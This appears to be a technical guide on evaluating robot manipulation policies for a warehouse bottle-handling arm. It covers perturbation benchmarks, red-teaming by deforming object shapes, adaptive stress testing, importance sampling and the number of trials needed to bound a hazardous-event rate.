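*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) tested policies trained on real-robot data in new simulated scenes. On 120 household tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 28% of trials, or 15% with vaguer instructions. In perturbed versions of two simple tasks, it succeeded in 90 to 100% of trials under all the lighting changes, but in 85% when the outside camera moved and 60% when the wrist camera moved. The LIBERO-Plus results suggest that a wrist camera can compensate for a displaced outside camera, but the policy then depends on the wrist camera staying in place. Tests of the bottle arm should therefore include a bent or loose wrist mount as well as a knock to the overhead camera.

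### Why RoboPRO found smaller losses

In *RoboPRO*, Li, Eret and colleagues (2026) came close to the opposite conclusion about perturbations. They tested three models, including π0.5, on simulated two-armed tasks in an office, a study and two kitchens. Thirteen perturbations reduced each model's success rate by only 2 points on average. Clutter did more harm. When the team placed 6 to 15 obstacles around the arms' usual route, π0.5's success rate across all 80 tasks fell from 70% to 61%, and the share of trials with a collision rose from 12% to 32%.

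The table compares the results for π0.5 on four benchmarks, in percent. The teams trained it on different data, so it is not the same policy in every row.

| Benchmark | Normal | Average under perturbation | Worst result reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus | 97 | 85 | 72, camera moved |
| LIBERO-MOR | 97 | 63 | 33, image out of focus |
| RoboLab, 120 tasks | 28 | Not given | 15, vaguer instructions |
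| RoboPRO, 12 tasks | 65 | 63 | 58, reworded instructions |

RoboPRO's training data were unusually varied. Half of the 16,000 demonstrations took place in clutter, and each task came with 20 wordings of its instruction. Li and colleagues also trained π0.5 on smaller sets of 8,000 demonstrations. The model succeeded in 24% of cluttered trials on 12 tasks when all of its training scenes were uncluttered, and in 50% when half were cluttered.

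Fei and colleagues saw a similar effect. After they trained one model on more than 20,000 demonstrations with perturbations, its success with a moved camera rose from 56% to 93%. The camera angles in the new demonstrations differed from those in the test by only five degrees. With altered starting poses, which the new demonstrations did not include, success rose only from 22% to 30%. A high score under perturbation may therefore show that the test conditions were within the variation the policy was trained on, which is useful evidence if the training data also covered the site's conditions.

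The perturbations in RoboPRO are also mild. Its blur is as weak as the mildest out-of-focus setting in LIBERO-MOR. The strongest setting in LIBERO-MOR is eight times as wide and reduced π0.5's success to zero. RoboPRO shakes the image by up to five pixels, but it doesn't move the camera to a new position, change the arm's starting pose, cover part of the image or delay the commands, which are the changes that caused most of the drop in success elsewhere. Perturbation strength doesn't fully explain the difference in results, though. π0.5 lost 24.5 points at the mildest blur setting in LIBERO-MOR, while its success rose slightly under visual changes in RoboPRO. This is another reason to suspect an unrelated cause for the drop in LIBERO-MOR.

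A policy's success rate in normal trials limits how many percentage points it can lose in perturbed ones. In Colosseum V2, π0.5 succeeded in 21% of normal one-armed trials and 13% of two-armed ones, so on the two-armed tasks it could lose at most 13 points on average, however fragile it was. A policy that starts at 97% can lose far more points, and it may have barely succeeded in many of its normal trials. The share of its normal success rate that a policy keeps is a fairer comparison, but it is unreliable when that rate is very low, because a few lucky trials can change it a lot.

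The studies also differ in how much chance could affect their results. RoboLab used ten trials per task, and Yang and colleagues warn that with so few, a single task's success rate could be wrong by about 30 points either way. They recommend at least 100 trials to draw conclusions about one task. RoboPRO's perturbation results come from 12 tasks. If each condition had 40 trials per task, as in the main tests, the typical random error in a success rate would be about 2 points, as large as the average loss. The section after next explains how to calculate these margins.

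### Checking a supplier's table

Suppose a supplier tells the warehouse managers that its policy succeeds in 95% of normal trials and 91% of perturbed ones (invented figures). The managers should ask for the results of blanking and swapping each input, and for the separate figures that were averaged, before they treat the four-point drop as good news.

An average success rate can hide near-total failure under one type of change. In LIBERO-Plus, w²VLA succeeded in 70% of trials overall, and its success rate fell by less than 2 points under lighting, background and image-noise changes. When the camera was moved, it succeeded in 10% of trials, even though the simulator supplied the target object's position in the image. In LIBERO-MOR, OpenVLA-OFT averaged 45% success under the four changes to its instructions. It succeeded in about 60% of trials under three of them, but in almost none when the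 fourth added an irrelevant clause. This result also calls for caution in interpreting the tests described above, because a model may make little use of an instruction's meaning and still fail when the text has an unfamiliar form.

Gains can also cancel out losses in an average. RoboPRO's 2-point average combines a 7-point loss for π0.5 from reworded instructions with a 4-point gain from visual changes. Li and colleagues attribute part of that gain to chance. Some perturbations make a task easier. Morgan and colleagues found that enlarging an object often helped because, for example, a bigger banana is easier to scoop up.

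No benchmark average is weighted to match the warehouse's operational profile. In LIBERO-MOR, camera problems account for almost half of the average and object changes for less than a tenth. Those proportions would be badly wrong for a site with fixed cameras and wet bottles. Chen and colleagues themselves say that users should look at the conditions relevant to their own application.

The managers should also check the units of any reported drop in success. Morgan and colleagues give π0.5's drop on two-armed tasks with paraphrased instructions as both 24% and 64%. The 24% appears to be in percentage points, over tasks with a normal success rate of at least 10%, while the 64% is a share of the normal success rate over all the tasks.

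The policy that does better in normal trials may do worse on site. In LIBERO-MOR, AVA-VLA succeeded in 95% of normal trials and CogACT in 94%, but in perturbed trials AVA-VLA succeeded in only 50% and CogACT in 58%. The ranking can also change when policies are compared on safety instead of success. In RoboPRO's cluttered scenes, the model π0 succeeded in more trials than X-VLA (47% to 40%), but it also had collisions in more trials (45% to 39%).

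Simulated results also need checking on the real arm. Morgan and colleagues repeated five tasks on hardware with one ACT policy, under seven conditions. Simulated success rates explained about half of the variation in real ones (R² = 0.49). Simulation was better at predicting what share of its normal success rate the policy kept under each perturbation, with an average error of 12 percentage points. These predictions are accurate enough to help choose which conditions to test on the real arm, but far too coarse to show that a policy meets a limit of one hazardous event per 1,000 attempts.

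Robustness benchmarks often omit the most important result for safety, the number of hazardous events. LIBERO-Plus, LIBERO-MOR and Colosseum V2 report only success rates in their main results. RoboLab's software logs dropped objects, wrong grasps and gripper collisions. In one successful RoboLab trial, the robot also put an orange it hadn't been asked to move in the bin. RoboPRO counts a collision if an object other than the target moves more than a centimetre or turns more than about six degrees, or if the robot presses on furniture with a sustained force above ten newtons.

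By that definition, π0.5 completed 61% of its cluttered trials but only 48% without a collision. It succeeded with a collision in 13% of trials and failed with one in another 19%, so collisions occurred in 32% overall. A table that gave only success and collision-free success would leave out the failed trials with collisions, which are more than half of all trials with collisions. On longer tasks, which chain two to four skills, the share of trials that succeeded with a collision stayed at 9%, while the share that failed with one rose from 10% to 23%.

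Success and safety can even move in opposite directions. With visual perturbations in RoboPRO, X-VLA's success rate rose from 41% to 44% and its collision rate from 26% to 30%. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance, but a supplier who reported only the success rates would present a possible increase in risk as an improvement.

The definition of a collision has to suit the site, as do the rules about the order of events described earlier. The bottle arm's testers should record how far each neighbouring bottle moves and how close to the edge it ends up, so they can apply the warehouse's definition to every trial, including those where the arm never placed its bottle.

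## Searching for the conditions in which a policy fails

Random trials measure how often an arm fails, but they are a slow way to find the conditions in which it fails. In the invented figures used earlier, a clear bottle, lamp light and a camera more than one degree out of line occur together in one attempt in 5,000. Even if the arm always knocked over the bottle in those conditions, testers who drew conditions at random would need about 15,000 trials, or 250 hours, for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. Nearly all the other trials would repeat conditions that the arm handles well. A search instead uses the results of earlier trials to choose the conditions for later ones.

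### Closing in on a failure boundary

A simple search has two rounds. The first spreads trials across the whole range of conditions. The second concentrates them where the results were mixed, because conditions in which the arm always succeeds or always fails have little more to teach. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, applied this method to a simulated arm that picks up objects and puts them down. Kim works for AgentAI, the company behind the tool, and is the paper's only author, but has released the code and the trial records for others to check. The procedure has five steps:

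1. Choose the parameters. Kim used eight: friction, mass, off-centre weight, size, error in the joint positions, number of obstacles, shape and placement.
2. Spread out the trials. Kim used Latin hypercube sampling, which cuts each continuous range into as many slices as there are trials and uses every slice once. An arm with a two-finger gripper succeeded in 33.3% of 10,000 trials.
3. Find the mixed zone. Kim divided each of the five continuous ranges into ten bins and looked for those with a success rate between 30 and 70%.
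4. Run more trials there. Kim ran another 10,000 in the narrowed ranges, 30% of them with slippery, heavy objects.
5. Fit a boundary to all the results.

For the last step, Kim used logistic regression, a standard formula for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −1.469 + 3.691μ − 0.419m − 1.400μm

Here p is the probability of success, μ is the coefficient of friction and m is the mass in kilograms. On the boundary p is 0.5, which makes the left side zero, so the friction needed is

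μ* = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

This gives 0.43 for a 0.1 kg object and 0.82 for a 1 kg object, although the paper's text gives 0.62 for the 1 kg object. For a full 1.3 kg bottle, it gives 1.08, close to the highest friction tested.

Kim proposes turning such thresholds into operating limits, for example by refusing objects with friction below 0.49. At that limit, the arm fails about half the time. Even for the lightest object at the highest friction, the formula predicts only 95% success. A safety limit has to be set much further from the threshold, where failures are rare, but a curve fitted to a mix of successes and failures is least reliable there.

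The boundary also does not separate harmless failures from dangerous ones. Timeouts made up 38% of failures, dropped objects 27% and collisions 20%. At the highest friction, where the formula predicts the most success, collisions were the most common failure. The warehouse's testers should therefore map hazardous events separately. Few conditions will cause a hazardous event in 30 to 70% of trials, so it helps to record a graded measure, such as the smallest gap between the arm's elbow and the neighbouring bottle. The gap shrinks before any bottle falls, so the search can use it to choose which conditions to test next.

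It is unclear how much the second round helped. Kim reports that the fitted model rated a random failure as riskier than a random success 75.4% of the time before the second round and 78.0% after it, but that round also doubled the data, which may explain the rise. Kim also reports 75.4% for 20,000 spread-out trials, but the trials listed in the paper do not include such a run.

The boundary applies to a scripted controller, which follows programmed steps. A learned policy could fail in quite different conditions, such as under a lamp, and none of the eight parameters concerns lighting or cameras. The warehouse could use the same method but could not rely on this boundary.

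### Zero out of 68 in a second simulator

Kim also ran seven VLAs through 68 scenarios in Isaac Sim, the simulator used for the boundary. Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 had scored 97.65% on Libero after training on the benchmark's tasks, but it failed all 68 scenarios, each time by missing the object with its gripper. Kim concludes that academic benchmark scores do not predict readiness for deployment.

The result may reflect the test setup more than the model. GR00T failed even the 20 of 68 scenarios that were ordinary, with standard objects, standard lighting or a centred object, so there was no normal success rate for a perturbation to reduce. The other six models also scored zero, which suggests a shared cause. Kim states that the comparison held conditions fixed, but elsewhere lists different object models, cameras and layouts. The LIBERO-Plus results showed that moving the camera alone can make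 a policy fail, and an error in converting the model's commands could make every grasp miss. The scripted controller succeeded in every scenario, so the tasks were possible, but it may have used neither the camera images nor the command conversion.

Some evidence supports fragility. *GR00T N1.6*, by the student robotics club ETHRC, reports that another version of the model, trained on Libero, succeeded in 97 to 100% of trials on three Libero suites but in none of 54 trials on RoboCasa kitchen tasks with the same type of arm. The club attributes the failures to memorised training scenes. This is plausible, but the tasks and layouts were also new, so this test can't isolate the cause either.

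A policy that always fails in simulation may still succeed on a real robot. In *SimFoundry* (2026), GR00T N1.6 failed every simulated trial of two tasks but succeeded in 40% and 32% of the real ones. Simulation can also overstate a policy's performance. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every policy did better in simulation than on the real robot, by 9 to 31 percentage points. The next section therefore corrects simulated results with real trials.

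Someone could settle the question by rebuilding a Libero scene in Isaac Sim with the same objects, cameras and command format. If GR00T succeeded there, they could reintroduce the differences one at a time to see which one made it fail. Until then, the result is good evidence that a Libero score does not carry over to a new setup without further work, but it can't tell us much about how GR00T responds to small changes in a familiar setup.

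### Deforming objects until the grasp fails

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* by changing the shapes of objects. Their program starts from a digital model of an object that the robot handles well. It holds some points on the surface still, drags others, and calculates a smooth shape that fits. A vision-language model or a person chooses which points to drag. The policy then attempts the task with each new shape in a simulator, from many starting positions. The program keeps the shapes with the lowest success rates, moves a random selection of their points again, and repeats this for about ten rounds. It needs only the success rates, so it works without access to the policy's internals.

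In tests of a learned grasp planner on 22 household objects, the guided search found deformations that reduced the planner's success by an average of 76% from its normal level. Random deformations of points chosen by a simple rule reduced it by 63%, so failures were common enough for random changes to find many of them. When limited to small deformations, the search still reduced success by 58%.

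The team then 3D-printed some of the worst shapes and tested them on real arms, running 40 trials for each deformed plug and 20 for each deformed household object. They also retrained the plug-inserting policy in simulation on each bad plug shape together with the ordinary one.

| Real object | Success with ordinary shape | Success with deformed shape | Deformed shape after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
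| USB plug, first deformation | 90% | 22.5% | 90% |
| USB plug, second deformation | 90% | 55% | 82.5% |
| Mustard bottle | 80% | 30% | Not reported |
| Screwdriver | 90% | 35% | Not reported |

The simulator had predicted 25% and 45% for the two deformed plugs, close to the real results. The gains from retraining are large, but the team reports each retrained policy's results on only one deformed plug, the one it was trained on, so they don't show whether it would work with other difficult plugs. Retraining may also have reduced performance on the ordinary plug. Simulated success with that plug fell from 96% to 87.5% after training on the first deformation, although Goel and colleagues write that performance was preserved. Testers should run the search again on a retrained policy, because the old failures have become training examples.

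For the bottle arm, a similar program could vary the width of the neck, the slope of the shoulder and the size of the base. It should stay within the range of measurements of the bottles that suppliers deliver, because a failure on a shape that never arrives doesn't refute the claim. A failure just outside that range is still worth recording in case a supplier changes its bottle.

### Predicting failures from edited images

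Building an accurate simulator can take months. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, instead edited recorded camera images and predicted success without running the robot in the changed conditions. Their tool, RoboART, works in six steps:

1. Take images from the start of ordinary attempts that the policy did not train on.
2. Ask an image-editing model for a change, such as a person close to the table. It produces four versions of each image, and a vision-language model picks the best or rejects them all. The team made 100 edited observations per condition.
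3. Feed the edited images to the policy and read out its internal representation, a list of numbers that summarises what the network has extracted from them.
4. Measure how far this list lies from the nearest ones produced by training images.
5. Flag an image as an anomaly if the distance exceeds a threshold. The team set the threshold so that the share of ordinary images flagged matched the policy's ordinary failure rate, about 35%.
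6. Predict a success rate equal to the share of edited images not flagged.

If 90 of 100 edited images exceed the threshold, for instance, the predicted success rate is 10%.

The team checked the predictions with more than 500 real trials, covering two diffusion policies and twelve conditions. The predicted and measured success rates differed by 0.10 on average for one policy and 0.19 for the other. With about 20 trials per condition, chance alone would produce an average difference of up to about 0.09. The first policy's errors could therefore be mostly due to chance, but the second's are about twice as large as chance would produce.

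Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut the first policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, even though the policies had trained on more than 3,000 demonstrations with objects in varied positions. A person standing close to the table made little difference. RoboART correctly predicted that the table height would matter much more than the person.

The team also collected about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions that RoboART rated worst for this policy. After retraining, the policy's success rate was two to seven times as high in those conditions and two to five times as high under other lighting and backgrounds, for which the team had collected no new data.

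RoboART predicts task success, not safety. If a policy ignores people, a person near the table may barely change its internal representation, as with the dummy hand on the shelf. RoboART would then correctly predict that the policy's success won't change. Its predictions also use only the start of an attempt, and it can't detect changes that don't show in an image, such as a heavier object. Majumdar and colleagues add that the image edits leave shadows unchanged and can make the overhead and wrist views inconsistent. The warehouse could use such a tool to rank 30 possible changes to the room, then run real trials on the few predicted to reduce success the most.

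### Finding the likeliest route to a failure

The searches above set the conditions before a trial begins. Some failures happen only after a sequence of events, such as a reflection during the grasp followed by a late camera image. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used it on prototypes of an aircraft collision avoidance system to find the most likely sequences of events leading to a near collision.

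*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) sets out the loop. At each time step, a search program chooses a disturbance. The simulator applies it, lets the system respond, and returns how likely the disturbance was and whether a failure has occurred. Reinforcement learning uses this information to improve the search over many runs. Among the sequences that end in failure, the aim is to find the one with the largest value of

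Σ log p(x_t | s_t)

where x_t is the disturbance at time t, s_t is the state of the simulator, and p is the probability density of that disturbance in that state.

Suppose the arm drops a bottle once its sideways errors add up to 6 mm, and the error at each step is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 2 mm (invented figures). Leaving out terms common to both cases, the log-likelihood of a single 6 mm error is −(6/2)²/2 = −4.5, and that of three 2 mm errors is 3 × −(2/2)²/2 = −1.5. The three small errors are therefore e³, or about 20, times as likely as the large one, so a tester who tried only large errors would miss the more likely failure.

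The likelihood term keeps the search realistic, because almost any system fails if the disturbances are strong enough. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the wrong lane at the last moment, which no driver could avoid. The method also works for policies that use cameras. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020), the disturbances are changes to the controller's input images.

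Another version of the method searches for sequences in which one system fails and another doesn't. The bottle arm's engineers could use it after each retraining to compare the new policy with the old one. A new policy can do better on average and still drop bottles in a situation that the old one handled.

The search can miss failures that exist. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, point out that a program rewarded for likely disturbances may learn to choose only those and never reach a failure. They simulated a car approaching a pedestrian crossing the road. Without a hint such as the distance between the two, other reinforcement learning methods could not find failures in some scenarios where Go-Explore did. A tester relying on those methods might have concluded that the car was safe.

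### Turning a targeted search into a failure rate

The share of trials that fail in a targeted search is not the failure rate in use, because testers chose the conditions for being dangerous. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each trial a weight:

w = (probability of these conditions in real use) / (probability of these conditions in the test plan)

The estimated rate is the sum of the weights of the failed trials divided by the total number of trials. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) first train a model to find the region where failures seem likely, then draw a share α of the trials from that region and the rest from ordinary conditions. The ordinary trials protect the estimate if the search has missed some failures, and they keep every weight at or below 1/(1 − α).

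Suppose a search suggests that the bottle arm's hazardous events cluster where the overhead camera is more than one degree out of line, which happens in 1% of the arm's work (all figures are invented). The team runs 2,000 simulated trials, half from that region and half from the whole operational profile. About 1,010 of the trials have a misaligned camera, and each of these gets a weight of 0.01/0.505, or about 0.02. The other 990 each get a weight of 1/0.5, or 2.

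If 50 of the misaligned trials end in a hazardous event and none of the others do, the raw rate is 25 per 1,000. The corrected rate is 50 × 0.02 / 2,000, or 0.5 per 1,000, which is within the limit. But a single hazardous event with the camera aligned counts as much as about 100 with it misaligned, the condition the team was worried about. It would add 2/2,000, or 1 per 1,000, and take the estimate over the limit.

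An estimate within the limit could still be luck, so Dietrich and colleagues also prove an upper bound. With probability at least 1 − β, the true rate is no higher than

estimate + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7 ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)(1 − α))

where N is the number of trials and V is the variance of the weighted results. For 95% confidence and the 2,000 trials above, the last term alone is 8.6 per 1,000. It falls below 1 per 1,000 only after more than 17,000 trials, even if none of them fails. Plain random sampling could support the same limit with 3,000 trials and no hazardous events. The formal bound therefore suits a simulator that can run tens of thousands of trials overnight, not a real arm.

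The published gains over plain sampling vary. In a simulated cruise-control example with a true failure rate of 0.845%, the new bound converged much faster than the plain-sampling bound. For a simulated drone with a true rate of about 1.37%, the new bound was 1.38% after a million trials, compared with 1.43% from plain sampling. The learned failure region for the drone had missed some of the failures, and the team drew only 15% of the trials from that region.

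*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, published by DNV, which employs one of the paper's authors, explains that the bound holds only if the simulator is accurate enough and the assumed frequencies are right. If the camera is misaligned in 3% of the bottle arm's work instead of 1%, the 50 events imply a rate of about 1.5 per 1,000, and the claim no longer holds.

### Inputs chosen by an attacker

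Importance sampling can't give an attack a meaningful weight, because attacks have no natural frequency. A search for attacks therefore drops the likelihood term and looks for the most harmful attack the attacker could carry out, so its result is a worst case rather than a rate. Publication counts can't supply a frequency either, because they reflect researchers' attention rather than the probability of an attack, as Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, their review of 58 records of attacks.

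A successful attack shows that a person with a certain kind of access can cause a certain outcome, so the tester should state what access the attack needed. For an attack through the physical scene, the tester also has to show that it works at real distances and viewing angles and in real light, because an edit to stored pixels may fail under any of these conditions.

The bottle arm's operating domain excludes deliberate attacks, so a successful attack doesn't refute the claim about its failure rate. The warehouse still has to justify the exclusion by showing who can place objects in view of the cameras, change the instruction or reach the arm's computer. It should also assume that an attack on the policy succeeds, and check that the attacker couldn't also alter the scanner or the force limit. If the same harmful input could occur by accident, for example as a pattern on a delivery box, the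 ordinary tests should include it, along with how often it is expected to occur.

### What a search result supports

When a search finds a failure, testers should first repeat it with new random numbers and, where safe, on the real arm, because a fault in the simulator may have caused it. One confirmed failure within the operating domain refutes a claim that the arm never drops a bottle. To refute a claim about a rate, testers also need to know how common the condition is. Suppose the arm drops 3% of bottles when low sun shines through the loading door (these figures are also invented). If low sun affects 5% of attempts, it causes 1.5 hazardous events per 1,000 attempts, and the claim is false however well the arm works the rest of the time. If it affects 1%, it causes 0.3 per 1,000, and the claim may still be true.

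The managers could respond by removing low sun from the operating domain. That works only if something prevents the arm from working in low sun, such as a blind on the door or a light sensor that pauses the arm.

A search that finds no failures supports the claim only to the extent that it would have found any that existed. Lee and colleagues note that such methods generally can't prove that failures are absent. A supplier who reports a search that found no failures should at least state which factors were varied, over what ranges, in which simulator and for how many trials. Even then, the managers wouldn't know how good the search is at finding failures.

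They can measure this by planting known faults, like software engineers who insert bugs to check their tests. Someone outside the search team could prepare 20 altered versions of the bottle arm's software. One might open the gripper a centimetre too high when a clear bottle comes from the back corner of the crate under lamp light. Another might aim 15 mm to the left when two bottles touch and the image is dim. Each fault should appear in only about one attempt in 1,000, since common faults are easy to find. The search team would receive these versions mixed with a few unaltered ones, with the same number of trials for each as in the real search.

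If the team finds 18 of the 20 faults, the managers can be 95% confident that the search would find at least about 70% of faults like these. The team should also run random sampling for the same number of trials on the same versions. If random sampling also finds 18, the faults were too easy to find to be a good test of the search.

Faults that people invent may differ from those a network acquires in training. Old versions of the policy contain more realistic faults, which engineers have since fixed. Failures that first appeared on the real arm are the most useful. If the arm once dropped wet bottles and the search can't find that failure in the old version, the simulator probably doesn't model wet glass, and the team needs to add it before searching the current version again.

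## Estimating a failure rate from real and simulated trials

The warehouse's claim is that the bottle arm has fewer than 1 hazardous event per 1,000 attempts, averaged over real use. A search can show that the arm drops bottles in low sun, but it doesn't measure how often hazardous events happen in real use. To support the claim, testers run the final version of the policy in conditions drawn at random from the operational profile and count the hazardous events. A count of zero doesn't mean the true rate is zero, so they also have to work out how high it could be.

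### How many trials the claim needs

Let p be the true chance of a hazardous event in one attempt. If attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one gives no information about the next, the chance of n attempts without an event is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which a run this clean would happen only 5% of the time, so it solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small, so the bound is close to 3/n. After 300 attempts without an event, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. For the bottle arm's limit of 1 in 1,000, the exact equation gives 2,995 attempts without an event, or about 50 hours at a minute each.

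At 95% confidence, an arm whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing the test. The probability that a passing arm meets the claim isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how good the arm was likely to be before the test.

Published trial counts are far smaller. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 learning-based methods for multi-fingered robot hands. Of the 89 papers that reported real-robot experiments, 19 did not give the number of trials. Among those that gave a count for each task or condition, the most common count was ten.

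Suppose a policy succeeds in 20 out of 20 trials. Researchers usually report a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% on each side. Its lower end is the success rate s at which s^20 = 0.025, or 83.2%. (The Wilson formula, an approximation that Abuelsamen uses, gives 83.9%.) This result therefore doesn't rule out a policy that fails one time in six.

If one hazardous event occurs, the bound is the value of p at which the probability of at most one event in n attempts is 0.05. This means solving (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05, and the arm needs 4,742 attempts instead of 2,995. The table extends the calculation to three events. Its last column gives the chance of passing for an arm with a true rate of 1 in 3,000, a third of the limit.

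| Hazardous events allowed | Attempts needed | Time at one minute each | Chance that the better arm passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 50 hours | 37% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 79 hours | 53% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 105 hours | 65% |
| 3 | 7,752 | 129 hours | 74% |

Even this better arm would fail the zero-event test almost two times in three. To have a 90% chance of passing, an arm would need a true rate of about 1 in 28,000. If the engineers expect the arm to be good but not that good, a longer test that allows a few events makes more sense. They have to choose the row before the first attempt.

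### What makes the bound too low

The formula assumes independent attempts, but attempts made on the same day share the same daylight, camera position and batch of bottles. Suppose the team runs 3,000 attempts in 30 sessions of 100, and outcomes within a session have a correlation of 0.05 (invented figures). A standard rule from survey statistics divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the session size and r the correlation. Dividing by 5.95 leaves the equivalent of about 500 independent attempts, which raises the bound from 1 to about 6 per 1,000. If no event occurs, the team can't estimate the correlation from the results. The team can reduce the problem by drawing new conditions for every attempt where possible and spreading the work over many days, deliveries and operators.

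Abuelsamen points out that for a claim about unfamiliar objects, the number of objects tested matters more than the number of trials. Three thousand attempts with four types of bottle, for example, are weak evidence about a fifth type, even though they are good evidence about the four tested. Abuelsamen calculates that estimating the success rate on unfamiliar objects to within ten percentage points takes 93 objects.

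Another error is to extend a test because of its results. Suppose the team plans 2,995 attempts, sees one event, and continues to 4,742. An arm exactly at the limit can now pass either by completing the first run without an event (a 5.0% chance) or by having one event in the first run and none in the extension (a 2.6% chance). The test therefore passes such an arm 7.6% of the time, and every further extension increases that figure.

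Choosing the best of several policies has a larger effect. If the engineers train ten versions, each with a failure rate exactly at the limit, and give each the zero-event test, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. They can run a fresh test on the version they choose, or make the test stricter for all ten by requiring 5,296 attempts without an event from each, which keeps the overall chance of a false pass at 5%.

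Finally, the team must test the same version that the warehouse installs. Gao and colleagues cite an experiment in which engineers stored the weights of OpenVLA, a public VLA, at 8-bit precision to save memory. This slowed the model, and its success rate on a real robot fell from 71.3% to 58.1%. With 80 trials per version, either chance or the delay could explain the drop. Even a change made to save memory can therefore call for a new test.

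### Looking at the results after every trial

Fixing the number of trials in advance is inconvenient, because researchers may have to finish 50 trials when the first 15 have settled the matter. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, simulated comparing two policies by rerunning a standard statistical test after each new result. When the policies were equally good, this repeated testing produced a false winner more often than the test's stated error rate allowed.

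Their alternative, STEP, is a sequential test, designed for repeated looks at the data. The testers first set the largest number of trials they can run and an acceptable chance of a false result, and software computes a decision rule from these. After each pair of trials, one with each policy, the testers look up the two success counts in the rule to see whether to stop or continue. The software spreads the permitted chance of error evenly over the trials and, within that limit, allows stopping in as many situations as possible.

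In a towel-folding task on a real robot, a briefly trained policy succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and a longer-trained version in 92%. STEP would have ended the comparison after 19 trials of each. It reached no decision between two VLAs that succeeded in 68% and 76% of 100 trials, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the paper's experiments, STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods.

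A successor, N-SCORE, accepts graded scores, such as 0.75 for a robot that completes three steps out of four. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe a running measure of evidence, X, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials, the software updates it:

X_new = X_old × (1 + ξ(r_1 − r_0))

Here r_1 and r_0 are the scores of the new and old policies, and ξ is a stake between 0 and 1 that the software sets using only earlier trials. If the new policy is no better than the old one, X does not tend to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so the testers can stop as soon as X reaches 20. With a stake of 0.5 and a new policy that scores 0.5 higher every time, X grows by a quarter per pair and passes 20 after 14 pairs.

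On five real-robot tasks, a fixed plan of 50 trials per policy would have taken 500 trials. STEP, which uses only success or failure, needed 376, and N-SCORE, which uses graded scores, needed 286. An older general-purpose method needed 260 with the same graded scores, so most of the reduction on these tasks came from the scores rather than from N-SCORE itself.

Enough trials to show which of two policies is better may be too few to show that either is safe. If one policy drops 3% of its bottles and another drops 30%, a few dozen trials will show which is better, but both rates are far above the warehouse's limit. Confirming that an event is rare always takes many trials. A progress score, like a success rate, can leave out the harm altogether.

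Testers can still use a sequential test for a failure rate. For the bottle arm, X could start at 1, grow by a factor of 0.9998/0.999 after each attempt without a hazardous event, and shrink to a fifth after each event. Each factor is the probability of that outcome at a rate of 1 in 5,000 divided by its probability at 1 in 1,000. The arm passes when X reaches 20, which takes 3,743 attempts if no events occur, plus about 2,010 for each event that does. Testers can check the results at any time and don't have to fix the number of allowed events in advance. But if no events occur, the arm needs about 750 more attempts to pass than under the fixed plan.

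A sequential test cannot reduce the 2,995 trials required. An arm whose event rate is exactly at the limit would have more than a 5% chance of completing any shorter run without an event, so a test that accepted arms after such a run would exceed the 5% error rate allowed.

### Weighting by the operational profile

Testers don't have to run each condition as often as it occurs in use, provided that they correct for the difference afterwards. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, divide the possible inputs into small regions, or cells, and calculate the overall failure rate as

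λ = Σ Op_i λ_i

where Op_i is the probability that the next input in real use falls in cell i, and λ_i is the probability that the system fails on an input from that cell. To estimate Op_i, they fit a smooth distribution to recorded inputs. To estimate λ_i, they feed the system random inputs from the cell and count the failures.

They designed the model for image classifiers but illustrate it with a simpler classifier that takes two numbers as input. With 62,500 cells, this classifier's unweighted average failure rate was 0.30%, but the weighted rate was 0.49%, because it failed more in the cells that occurred more often. The paper gives a 97.5% upper bound of 0.4899%, barely above the estimate. This bound matches the paper's formula only if the values listed as variances are standard deviations. If they are variances, the bound should be about 0.88%.

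For a robot policy, a cell has to be a set of conditions for a whole attempt, such as clear bottles under the lamps, because no single command is the correct label for an image and a hazardous event may result from hundreds of commands. The basic formula also fails when events are rare. It derives each cell's uncertainty from the variation in the results, so if no attempt in any cell ends in an event, both the estimate and its upper bound are zero.

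When a test produces no events, a safer bound comes from assuming that all the risk lies in the condition tested least relative to its share of real use. If condition i makes up a share w_i of real use and the team ran n_i attempts in it, the 95% upper bound on the overall rate is about 3 times the largest w_i/n_i. The table shows this bound per 1,000 attempts for three invented plans for the bottle arm. The last two columns show the bounds when the three conditions make up 80%, 10% and 10% of the work, and when they make up 60%, 20% and 20%.

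| Plan | Green bottles, daylight | Green bottles, lamps | Clear bottles, lamps | Bound at 80/10/10 | Bound at 60/20/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| In proportion to 80/10/10 | 2,400 | 300 | 300 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
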